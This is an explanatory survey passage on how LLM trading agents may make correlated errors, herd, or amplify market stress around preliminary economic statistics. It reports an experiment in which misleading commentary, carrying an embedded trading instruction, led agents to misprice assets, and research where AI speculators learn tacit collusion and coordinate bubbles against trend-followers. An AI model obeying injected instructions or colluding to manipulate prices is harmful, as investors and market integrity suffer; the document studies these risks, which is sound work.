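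Errors in preliminary statistics might also persist because traders have less reason to look for them. In *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*, a later version of their model, Dugast and Foucault studied what happens when rough information becomes cheaper to trade on. Prices reflect it sooner, which leaves less profit for slower, more accurate analysis. Fewer traders then pay for that analysis, and prices can end up less accurate overall. If cheap agents all trade on the headline jobs figure, studying the tax records that reveal the benchmark revision in advance may become less worthwhile. This result is theoretical and depends on how much the early trading reduces the later profit.

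### Tracing a crash to LLM agents

None of the four events can be traced to LLM agents. The first three happened before such agents existed, and the known causes of the fourth are a misreading and the people who repeated it. Wang and Saxena warn that LLM agents could cause or deepen a crash, citing simulations and tests in which models sold everything after reading old hoaxes. These results are evidence only of what the agents might do in a real market.

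If LLM agents contributed to a crash, the public might not find out for some time. The official inquiry into May 2010 took almost five months and the one into October 2014 almost nine, and both relied on confidential records that identified each account. A similar event in the autumn of 2026 could easily still be under investigation. Even the confidential records would show only which firm or customer had traded. To tell whether a language model had made the decision, investigators would need such orders to be labeled, much as EBS labeled orders that came from computers.

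## The MIT experiment: language-model traders given the same misleading information

Without such labels, most of the evidence on how LLM agents act together comes from experiments. The most direct one is in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), the paper whose risk-floor formula the worked model uses. Ross and colleagues, most of them at MIT, measured how similarly various language models trade, then placed some of the models in a simulated market and gave them accurate or misleading information. The market had no economic statistics, so the experiment is evidence about correlated agents and bears on noisy data only by analogy.

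### Splitting each order in two

A trade can correct a price or distort it, and in a real market it is often impossible to tell which at the time. In a simulation the researchers choose the asset's true value, F, so they can compare every order with the gap between F and the current price, P. They divided agent i's order, a, into two parts:

a(i) = λ(i) × (F − P) + r(i)

The first part of the order is corrective, meaning that it moves the price towards the true value. The coefficient λ comes from a regression of the agent's orders on the gap between the true value and the price. It is the number of shares the agent tends to buy for each dollar the asset is underpriced. The rest of the order is the residual, r. If an agent with a λ of 1.2 sees a price of $100 when the true value is $120, its corrective order is 24 shares. If it buys 30, the residual is +6.

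A residual is not necessarily a mistake. An agent may buy more than the gap implies because the price has been rising, or less because it is short of cash. The market's risk floor comes from residuals that are correlated across agents, whatever their causes.

### More capable models trade more alike

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models 64 invented market scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained and calculated how closely the residuals matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

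Ross and colleagues tested two possible predictors of a pair's correlation, the average capability of the two models and whether the same company had made both. For capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and an Elo rating based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Both are general measures unrelated to trading. On both, more capable pairs had more strongly correlated residuals. The regressions explained 47.5 percent of the variation between pairs with the Elo rating and 58.0 percent with MMLU-Pro. Coming from the same company had no significant effect in either regression.

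The residual variance of a single model was 0.021. The floor, the variance that remains however many such models trade, was 0.010, or about half of that. The ratio implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so by the worked model's formula the crowd is equivalent to at most 2.1 independent agents. Averaging five answers removes some of the randomness that a real agent would have, so single orders would be less correlated. The floor would be the same, because independent randomness cancels out in a large crowd.

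The residuals include any shared response to trends, volatility and analysts' views, and some of those responses may be sensible. The result therefore shows that the models' actions are correlated, but not necessarily that their errors are. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less information than 21 independent observations.

The finding on providers is weaker still. The paper lists capability scores for eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and even a large effect could easily go undetected in three pairs. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation, but their data are hardly enough to establish this.

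### Accurate signals and misleading comments

The second experiment put LLM agents into a market for a single asset. The asset's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. The agents received the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy signal of the true value. They traded alongside random traders, who bought and sold without regard to value. The price then moved in proportion to the difference between total buying and total selling.

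As LLM agents replaced random traders, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily for all three models tested. Agents that buy together when an asset is too cheap push its price up to its true value sooner. The correlated currency-trading programs of the 2000s had a similar effect when they closed gaps between exchange rates.

In the third experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral version, these were generic remarks that pointed in different directions, for example that the company had beaten its earnings forecast. In the misleading version, the agents read in all eight pieces that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and that they should trade on a lower estimate, although the signal was as good as before.

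With neutral comments, the LLM agents still tracked the true value better than random traders did. With misleading comments, mispricing rose steeply as the agents' share of the market grew, reaching five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders when all the traders were LLM agents.

The comments reversed the agents' response to good news. An agent that relies on them values an asset with a signal of $120 at only about $92 to $96. When the true value jumps from $100 to $120 and the price is still near $100, the agent sells when it should buy. All the other agents received the same comments, so they sell too.

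The table shows each model's results when all the traders were LLM agents. An order counts as correct if it moves the price towards the true value.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | λ, accurate information | Average mispricing, accurate information | Correct orders, neutral comments | Correct orders, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite* | 72.4% | 1.51 | $1.33 | 100% | 68% |
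| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | $1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | $2.10 | 100% | 42% |

*The paper calls the model in the experiment with comments Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The agents could have reached an accuracy of 42 to 68 percent without guessing. An agent that always followed the comments would still trade in the correct direction whenever the price was above the true value, as it might be just after the fall to $90.

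The more capable the model, the more the comments misled it. This fits the paper's title, but three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The researchers ran each condition only five times in the second experiment and three times in the third, which is probably enough to establish a fivefold increase in mispricing but not to rank the models. The comments also contained an instruction, so the most capable model may have been misled most because it was the best at following instructions.

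The first result concerns correlation between different models, but each simulated market in the third contained copies of only one model. A mixed market would probably fail in much the same way if every agent read the same false comments. Ross and colleagues argue this mathematically but did not test it.

### How far the result applies to statistics

Adding agents does not cancel an error in information they all share, just as it does not cancel measurement error in the worked model. This is the finding that applies most clearly to statistical releases. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the experiment differs from a statistical release in several ways.

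The comments were wrong in the same direction for the whole simulation, whereas a first estimate may be too high one month and too low the next. First estimates sometimes have long runs of one-sided errors, as in 2025, but those errors are much smaller than the ones in the comments. If traders fully believed the comments, they would misprice the asset by 20 to 23 percent, compared with 0.75 percent in the worked model when traders take a typical jobs-report error at face value.

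Repetition also made the comments more persuasive than the evidence justified. The agents read eight comments in every round, but together these provided no more evidence than one, like the three reports of a tariff pause in April 2025. News services repeat the headline figure from each monthly jobs report many times, and an agent that treats each story as fresh confirmation would make a similar mistake.

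The comments in the third experiment gave trading advice, which a jobs report does not. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Comments that disputed the signal without giving advice would have separated obedience from misjudgment. Models also followed their prompts in a study cited by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents. In that study, they copied analyst ratings that appeared in their context.

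The most important difference is that the agents in the experiment trusted an accurate signal too little, whereas the concern about preliminary statistics is that agents will trust an inaccurate figure too much. An agent that readily discounts a number when told it is unreliable might handle a jobs report well, because the agency publishes its margin of error. On this reading, the third result is mildly encouraging, though a technical note on sampling error is much less emphatic than eight comments that all say the same thing.

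Even a model that correctly interprets the margin of error may not trade accordingly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on investment decisions that included cues irrelevant to the payoff. The models' probability estimates stayed close to the statistically correct ones, but the cues changed which investments they recommended. A test of whether agents discount noisy releases should therefore examine their orders as well as their estimates.

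The MIT market could be adapted for such a test. The agents would receive an occasional official estimate of the asset's value instead of commentary. Each estimate would have a random error in either direction, a published standard error and a later revision. Adding traders who know the true value or wait for the revision would also help, because the only other traders in the existing version act at random and nobody profits from the agents' mistakes.

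The models were also weaker than those available in December 2026. If the trend in the first result continues, newer models will trade more alike. They may also be harder to fool with unsupported comments, so the third result could have changed in either direction.

### Similar mistakes in exams

Two larger studies support the link between capability and similarity, though they tested models on exam questions, not trading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often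 on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

The 349 models form more than 60,000 pairs, so this study can detect effects too small to find with 21 pairs. Sharing a provider raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 points on the smaller one, both statistically significant. The effect was not significant in a third dataset, of 20 models that rated job applicants. A shared provider therefore seems to matter somewhat, contrary to what the MIT result suggests, but even models from different providers are far from independent.

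Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Two independent models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will both be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time, which makes 82 percent agreement by chance. A standard adjustment is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

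If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model assigns to each answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions seemed to explain only a little of this.

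Some of the agreement in both studies may come from exam questions with a faulty answer key, where two good models that give the same "wrong" answer may both be right. This would affect accurate models most, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Training on human preferences is one likely cause of similarity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* compared models before and after they were trained to favour the answers people prefer. The correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, suggests that this kind of training may also make different models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues likewise found the trend towards similar errors stronger in models trained to follow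 instructions.

### Forecasts and live stock calls

Forecasting is more like trading than taking an exam is, but correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

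Each error, however, is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing choose probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.77. The models did much better than such forecasters, so the shared outcome does not fully explain the result, but the reported figure clearly overstates how much of their error the models share. The residuals in the MIT experiment contain no random outcome, so they do not have this problem.

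Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent of the time after a fall. Whether a call was right or wrong had a correlation of 0.96 across the models, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

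These figures come from live markets, but they exclude days when any model's call was "hold". Of all DeepSeek's calls, 27.5 percent were "sell", so the models disagreed more than the unanimous days suggest. The choice of stocks probably matters too. Zhang made 833 calls by hand, and 830 were "buy", so optimism about large technology companies was not limited to language models.

Common error also appears in simulated markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026) divides agents' prediction errors into a common part, which is the error of their average prediction, and the spread of individual predictions around that average. In markets where every agent used the same model, the common part tended to be larger for four of the five models that produced price bubbles. The Gemini models, which did not produce bubbles, had almost no common error, so copies of one model do not always share a large error.

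### The same data, different answers

Agents can also reach very different conclusions from identical data. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents worked separately and chose their own methods to answer the same six questions about how the market had changed.

One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6 percent a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5 percent a year. Both answers were right because the fund's price had roughly doubled. Estimates within each group were almost identical, with the middle half falling within a range of 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The instructions did define exactly how to measure the gap between buying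 and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had declined by a similar amount.

A jobs report raises both kinds of question. The headline payroll change is a single defined number, so agents told to trade on the surprise have little room to differ. Whether the labor market is weakening is a more open question. On 4 December 2026, when payrolls and the unemployment rate gave opposite signals, two copies of the same model could have answered it differently and traded in opposite directions.

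This variety can mostly disappear when agents see the same examples. After reading the five highest-rated reports, Gao and Xiao's agents tended to copy their methods, and the spread of estimates fell by 80 to 99 percent within several measures. Individual written criticism did not have this effect, because each agent received different comments. The spread grew for market efficiency, because the agents adopted a new method inconsistently.

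Forecasts also vary between models that have the same information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models identical market data and news and found large differences between their predictions, even between two Llama 4 models. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) found that models' earnings forecasts centred near the analysts' consensus, but only 41 percent fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts. Different forecasts can still have correlated errors. For example, if one model gives an event a 60 percent chance, another gives it 90 percent, and the event does not happen, both forecasts were too high.

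How varied the orders in a market are also depends on which agents choose to trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three small open models: Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They changed only the wording of a company's announcement of layoffs. Mistral agents placed 17.5 percent of the orders in that round when the text was plain and factual, and 57.4 percent when it was longer and explanatory. With the longer text, the agents' combined orders across the simulations also changed from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

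The explanatory text also included social cues, so it changed more than the announcement's length. A second study kept the facts identical and added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion. The shift between models was smaller but still averaged 21 percent of orders in the main sample and 14 percent in a repeat with different wording. The models were small and traded in an artificial market whose price could hardly move. If larger models respond the same way, two news services that describe the same loss of 6,000 jobs differently could bring different models into the market, and counting the models that investors have installed would not show how varied their orders are.

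## Experiments and field data on whether AI agents herd

If some agents misread an announcement, herding could spread the mistake to others that had read it correctly. Economists have long used laboratory games to study herding in people, and researchers have recently repeated some of these games with AI agents. Almost none of this work deals with economic statistics, so it is evidence about how agents behave as a group but not about how they respond to noisy data.

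### The case that AI agents calm markets

Many booms and panics grow because people stop estimating what an asset is worth and start watching one another. Traders who keep making their own estimates can stop the process. If they buy whenever the price drops below their estimate, they supply the kind of buy orders that were missing on 6 May 2010. In the worked model, such traders make the feedback fraction φ negative. With φ at −0.2, a fall of 1.00 percent shrinks to 0.83 percent.

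Language models behaved much like this in an experiment reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025). The experiment replicated a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London played a herding game in groups of eight.

The asset in the game is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, with white indicating 100 and blue indicating 0. In every round, the traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after each colour. A computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching order. The others see the trade but not the signal. The price starts at 50, and the computer adjusts it to reflect what each trade reveals, so a first purchase raises it to 70 and a second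 to 84.

Hansen and Lee put these rules into each model's standing instructions. Each round, a new message gave the agent the current price, the list of trades so far and its own earlier decisions and reasons. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

The game has two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. In the second, the computer sets the price as if there were only a 15 percent chance that the asset's value had changed, so the price moves too little. After a run of purchases, the asset is still underpriced, and buying can be the right choice even for a trader with an unfavorable signal.

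| Decision | People, first version | AI, first version | People, second version | AI, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, whichever colour | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one colour, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Place the same order on both colours | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Do nothing on both colours | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

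Hansen and Lee call the decisions in the first row rational. The third row includes herding, but no AI agent herded in either version. Every AI decision in that row went against the crowd, as agents bought after others had sold or sold after others had bought.

A second study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also supports the optimistic view. It used a different game, in which human traders usually produce a bubble and a crash. Markets of language models typically settled near the asset's true value, and most of the models predicted prices more accurately than people did. The currency-trading programs of the 2000s are a precedent from a real market.

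### Why the agents ignored the crowd, and when they followed it

The agents' written reasons show that their independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after white and 30 after blue, and ignored the information in earlier trades. One agent bought at a price of 15.52 despite a blue signal, because it valued the asset at 30. But the price was low because others had been selling on their own signals. Combining the price with the blue signal gives a value of about 7.

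In the second version, herding was the better choice in about 37 percent of the agents' decisions, but they never herded in those cases. When Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the agents when herding was optimal, the agents herded in 47 percent of all decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A financial firm would probably tune its agents for profit in a similar way, which could teach them to herd.

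Most other changes made little difference. The agents did not start to herd when the game lasted twenty rounds instead of eight, when the payoffs became worthless or enormous, or when the prompt described them as partly driven by greed and fear.

Replacing white and blue with green for good news and red for bad had little effect on average, but reversing them, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, although the instructions explained what the colours meant. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before. The copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make correlated mistakes without imitating one another because they shared a habit of reading red as bad.

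### Acting alone on the same number

Hansen and Lee's main result depends on each trader having a separate signal. Suppose eight agents each follow a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the signals are independent, more than half of the agents will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If all eight receive the same signal, they will all be wrong together 30 percent of the time. The agents ignore the crowd equally well in both cases. A payroll figure is an example of the second case, because every agent receives the same number.

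The paper's data give little support for its suggestion that AI could make traders' reactions to news more varied. In the second version, the agents followed the same rule in 97 percent of decisions, and their orders differed mainly because the experiment drew a separate signal for each trader. Hansen and Lee say that reliance on a few similar models is a separate concern, which their study does not address.

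Most agents told that a signal was 70 percent accurate valued the asset at 70 rather than 100, which is encouraging because it shows they could use a stated error rate. But they also neglected other evidence, which is more worrying. An agent with the same habit would estimate job growth from the release and its margin of error alone, ignoring what forecasters had expected. It would then use the published figure as its estimate, as Morris and Shin's traders do when they have no private information. This has not been tested with a real release, and including the forecast in the prompt might prevent it.

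### Investors leaving a fund

A run is a panic in which investors withdraw money because they expect others to. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a run on a mutual fund using two kinds of AI investor.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are active. Each active investor can redeem a share now for 1 or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W others redeem, an investor who stays receives

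[(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)] × 2θ

where θ measures the strength of the economy. If θ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.20. If all 29 other active investors redeem, it pays only 0.79, and redeeming is better. Both outcomes are therefore self-fulfilling. Below a θ of 0.5 an investor should redeem whatever the others do, and above a little over three-quarters an investor should stay.

The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a score for each action and updates the score after each try:

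new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

It usually picks the action with the higher score. It sometimes tries one at random, but less and less often over 500,000 rounds of training. The second kind was DeepSeek's R1 language model, which read a description of the game and decided once, without training. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy of the model with the same prompt.

| What investors know | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
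|---|---|---|
| The exact θ | All switch from redeeming to staying at about 0.56 | Split between redeeming and staying in the middle range |
| The exact θ, but the fund may default | Redeem far too often | Much the same as without default |
| Only a noisy private signal of θ | Redeem too often if signals are imprecise | Switch near the point that theory predicts |

In the second row, θ becomes the probability that the fund pays out at all, and the average payoff is unchanged. The Q-learning investors redeemed even when staying in the fund was better regardless of what the others did. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

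The scoring rule explains this. At a θ of 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row reduce a score of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run is about 1 in 3,000, so it will happen occasionally during long training. The investor then redeems except in rare experiments, so it seldom learns that the defaults were bad luck. Training can therefore teach a trading agent to overreact to noise.

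The language-model investors made different choices because the game gave them no information about what others would do. Some stayed invested because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to make the safe choice, treated the others' choices as a coin toss, or prepared for the worst. Private signals made their reasoning more alike. In the run with signals that the researchers examined, every copy concluded that others would redeem below some cutoff and calculated the cutoff for itself. According to an interview about the research (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), language models bring more stability but are harder to predict.

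This disagreement would not protect the fund from a bad statistic, because it appeared only in the middle range. When θ was below 0.5, all 30 language-model investors redeemed. If θ were 0.60 but a preliminary estimate put it at 0.48, investors that took the estimate at face value would all leave a sound fund. The experiment did not test an error shared by all investors, because they received either the exact θ or estimates with independent errors. It also used only one language model.

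### Bubbles in markets of AI traders

Unlike Hansen and Lee's asset, shares can be resold before their value is known. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) allowed resale in the same kind of bubble game that produced the optimistic result of 2025. Twenty copies of one model traded a share for 20 rounds. Each round, the share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5 percent, so the share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. The agents had the information to calculate this.

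The average price across 14 models rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but the models differed greatly. The table shows some of the paper's figures converted into a typical gap between price and value (the square root of the mean squared gap).

| Model | Typical gap | As a share of true value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 76% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 50% |
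| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 0.2% |

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because whether a bubble forms depends heavily on the model. In both the Llama and Gemini families, the newer version priced the share far better, so the problem may be fading. In some markets that mixed two models, the mispricing fell between the levels each model produced alone, but in others it was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

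Trend-chasing drove the bubbles. On average, a return of 10 percent in the latest round raised the agents' forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points, although the share's true value never changed. The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. When the price was above 14, their notes more often described a plan to sell to later buyers at a higher price, which shows that many agents had identified the share as overpriced.

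The chance to resell probably explains much of the contrast with Hansen and Lee's agents. A trader in the herding game holds the asset until the computer reveals its value, and so has no reason to care what others will pay. In the bubble game, as in a stock market, a buyer can resell, so the price they are willing to pay depends partly on future demand from other traders. Trend-chasing agents respond to past prices and need not have any private information to set aside, so they are not quite herding. In the worked model, however, trend-chasing raises φ, just as herding does.

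Ouyang and Sui also found that prompting agents to ride the trend made bubbles larger, while prompting them to focus on fundamental value made bubbles smaller. They suggest that regulators could require the second type of instruction in commercial trading agents. It worked in a market where every agent could calculate the true value. If the best available measure of fundamentals is a preliminary estimate with a large error, the same instruction could make agents follow the error more closely. It would also give every agent one more input in common.

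### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Field data on small investors suggest correlated action. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 complete ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The users were people asking for advice, not agents placing orders.

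| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility of five-minute prices | −9.0% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages, when the largest common factor explained 11.4 percent of the variation in their returns, against 17.0 percent at other times. In He's interpretation, ChatGPT gives many investors similar answers, so their errors no longer cancel out. This matches the risk floor in the worked model. The paper calls the effect "GenAI-induced herding" but distinguishes it from imitation.

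Prices offer some evidence that the shared trades were mistakes. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to keep falling for a few minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recover within three to five days. During outages, this pattern weakened and small investors went back to trading against overnight price moves, which helps to steady a market.

The size of the volatility effect is hard to believe, however. Small investors would need remarkable influence for a drop of about 6 percent in their trading to remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but market-wide volatility at any moment is the same for every stock, so the comparison rests on 21 outages and about a hundred earlier days. A few unusually quiet days among the 21 could produce much of the difference.

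The most direct measure of one-sided trading is also inconclusive. If ChatGPT made small investors buy or sell together, the imbalance between their purchases and sales should have shrunk when ChatGPT was offline. The average size of the imbalance did not change significantly during outages, but it fluctuated more. The paper presents this as evidence of lost coordination.

Other field studies cited by He are more favourable to AI. Cheng and colleagues, who also used outages, found that ChatGPT helped small investors trade on better information. Even-Tov and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, roughly the opposite of what the outage study discussed above would imply.

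Three of the 21 outages fell on days when US inflation figures came out, and a fourth on a day when the Federal Reserve released meeting minutes. Leaving out these four barely changed the estimated drop in trading. Three inflation releases are far too few to show whether prices overreact more to a statistic when ChatGPT is available, but the same method could test this once there have been more outages.

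### Speculators that lead trend-followers on

Informed traders can profit by correcting an overreaction, as in the worked model. Work by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, suggests that AI speculators might profit more by enlarging it first.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), studied reinforcement-learning traders with private information. Without any agreement, communication or intent, these traders learned to hold back from competing with one another, which raised their profits. In some markets, they did this by learning strategies in which a price move triggers a change in how they trade. In very noisy markets, they did it because a flaw in learning made them give up on competitive strategies too early. In a presentation at the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026)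 called the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

The newer paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, lets the speculators plan, so they consider how a trade now will change their opportunities later. The market also contains trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

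Suppose a share is worth $100. A few speculators buy together and push the price to $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price to $112, and the speculators sell to them before it collapses. One speculator acting alone might be too small to start the trend, and if one sells early the others lose, so the plan requires coordination. In the simulations, the algorithms learned to coordinate this way, trading aggressively together to create bubbles and selling together to end them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in October.

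The speculators know what the asset is worth and profit from traders who do not, so this is neither herding nor a shared misreading. The result is theoretical and does not involve economic statistics, but it weakens the argument that informed traders will quickly correct a reaction to a noisy release. If the first price move after a jobs report attracts trend-followers, a speculator who knows that the figure is mostly error may gain by joining the move and leaving before the revision. The trend-followers could be AI models, including several of Ouyang and Sui's.

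### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to run their own experiments. In a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The letter describes joint work with other countries on simulating how AI agents could amplify stress "through correlated behavior or 'herding'", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

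Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched on 4 June 2026, puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The partners are the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the London and Eurosystem centres of the BIS's innovation arm. According to *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare these models with rule-based portfolio managers under controlled conditions, observing how they interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints. The project's poster adds that the researchers will look for the causes of correlated behaviour, test whether stress and uncertainty amplify it, and try ways to change how the agents behave.

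The project is meant to produce a working prototype and a report. In the summer of 2026 the BIS still listed it as ongoing and gave no results. The published plans do not mention preliminary statistics, but the researchers could add official estimates and later revisions, as in the test outlined for the MIT market. They could then compare how far each type of manager moved the price before the revision.

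## Trading halts and loss limits: the rules and two simulations

Project Logos has not yet reported results, but exchanges and regulators already restrict trading programs. Some rules pause a whole market or a single share when prices move too fast, and others require brokers and trading firms to block some of their own orders. All these rules predate LLM agents. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 simulate similar controls in markets with many AI agents. Neither simulation includes an economic statistic, so the results are evidence only about correlated agents, and the link to noisy data has to come from the worked model.

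### Price-based halts

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The current version compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on US share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Another 15-minute pause, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

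The 7 percent breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

Limit Up-Limit Down covers individual shares. The exchanges developed it after May 2010, when many shares kept falling even after index futures had steadied. It keeps trades within a band around a reference price, the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

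Both rules apply only in regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The jobs report comes out at 8:30 a.m., so neither can interrupt the first hour of trading on it. Most of the reaction during that hour takes place in futures, where the exchanges have their own price limits and short pauses, and in Treasury bonds and currencies, which dealers trade without any market-wide circuit breaker.

### Controls at the broker and the trading firm

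SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The broker must check each order before sending it and block any that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. The SEC first enforced the rule against the broker Knight Capital. In August 2012, a faulty program at the firm sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million.

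The European Union's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm is a technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since 2018. It requires firms to test their programs before use, watch them in real time and limit the price, value and number of their orders. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

Wang and Saxena compared these requirements with 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a halt that works without first calling the language model, and none of the seven designs with released code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. They conclude that the designs don't meet the standard already set for older algorithms. The comparison is a little harsh, because these are research prototypes and the rules apply to whoever sends the order to the exchange. A broker still checks an order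 from a Robinhood customer's agent, however poorly the agent is designed.

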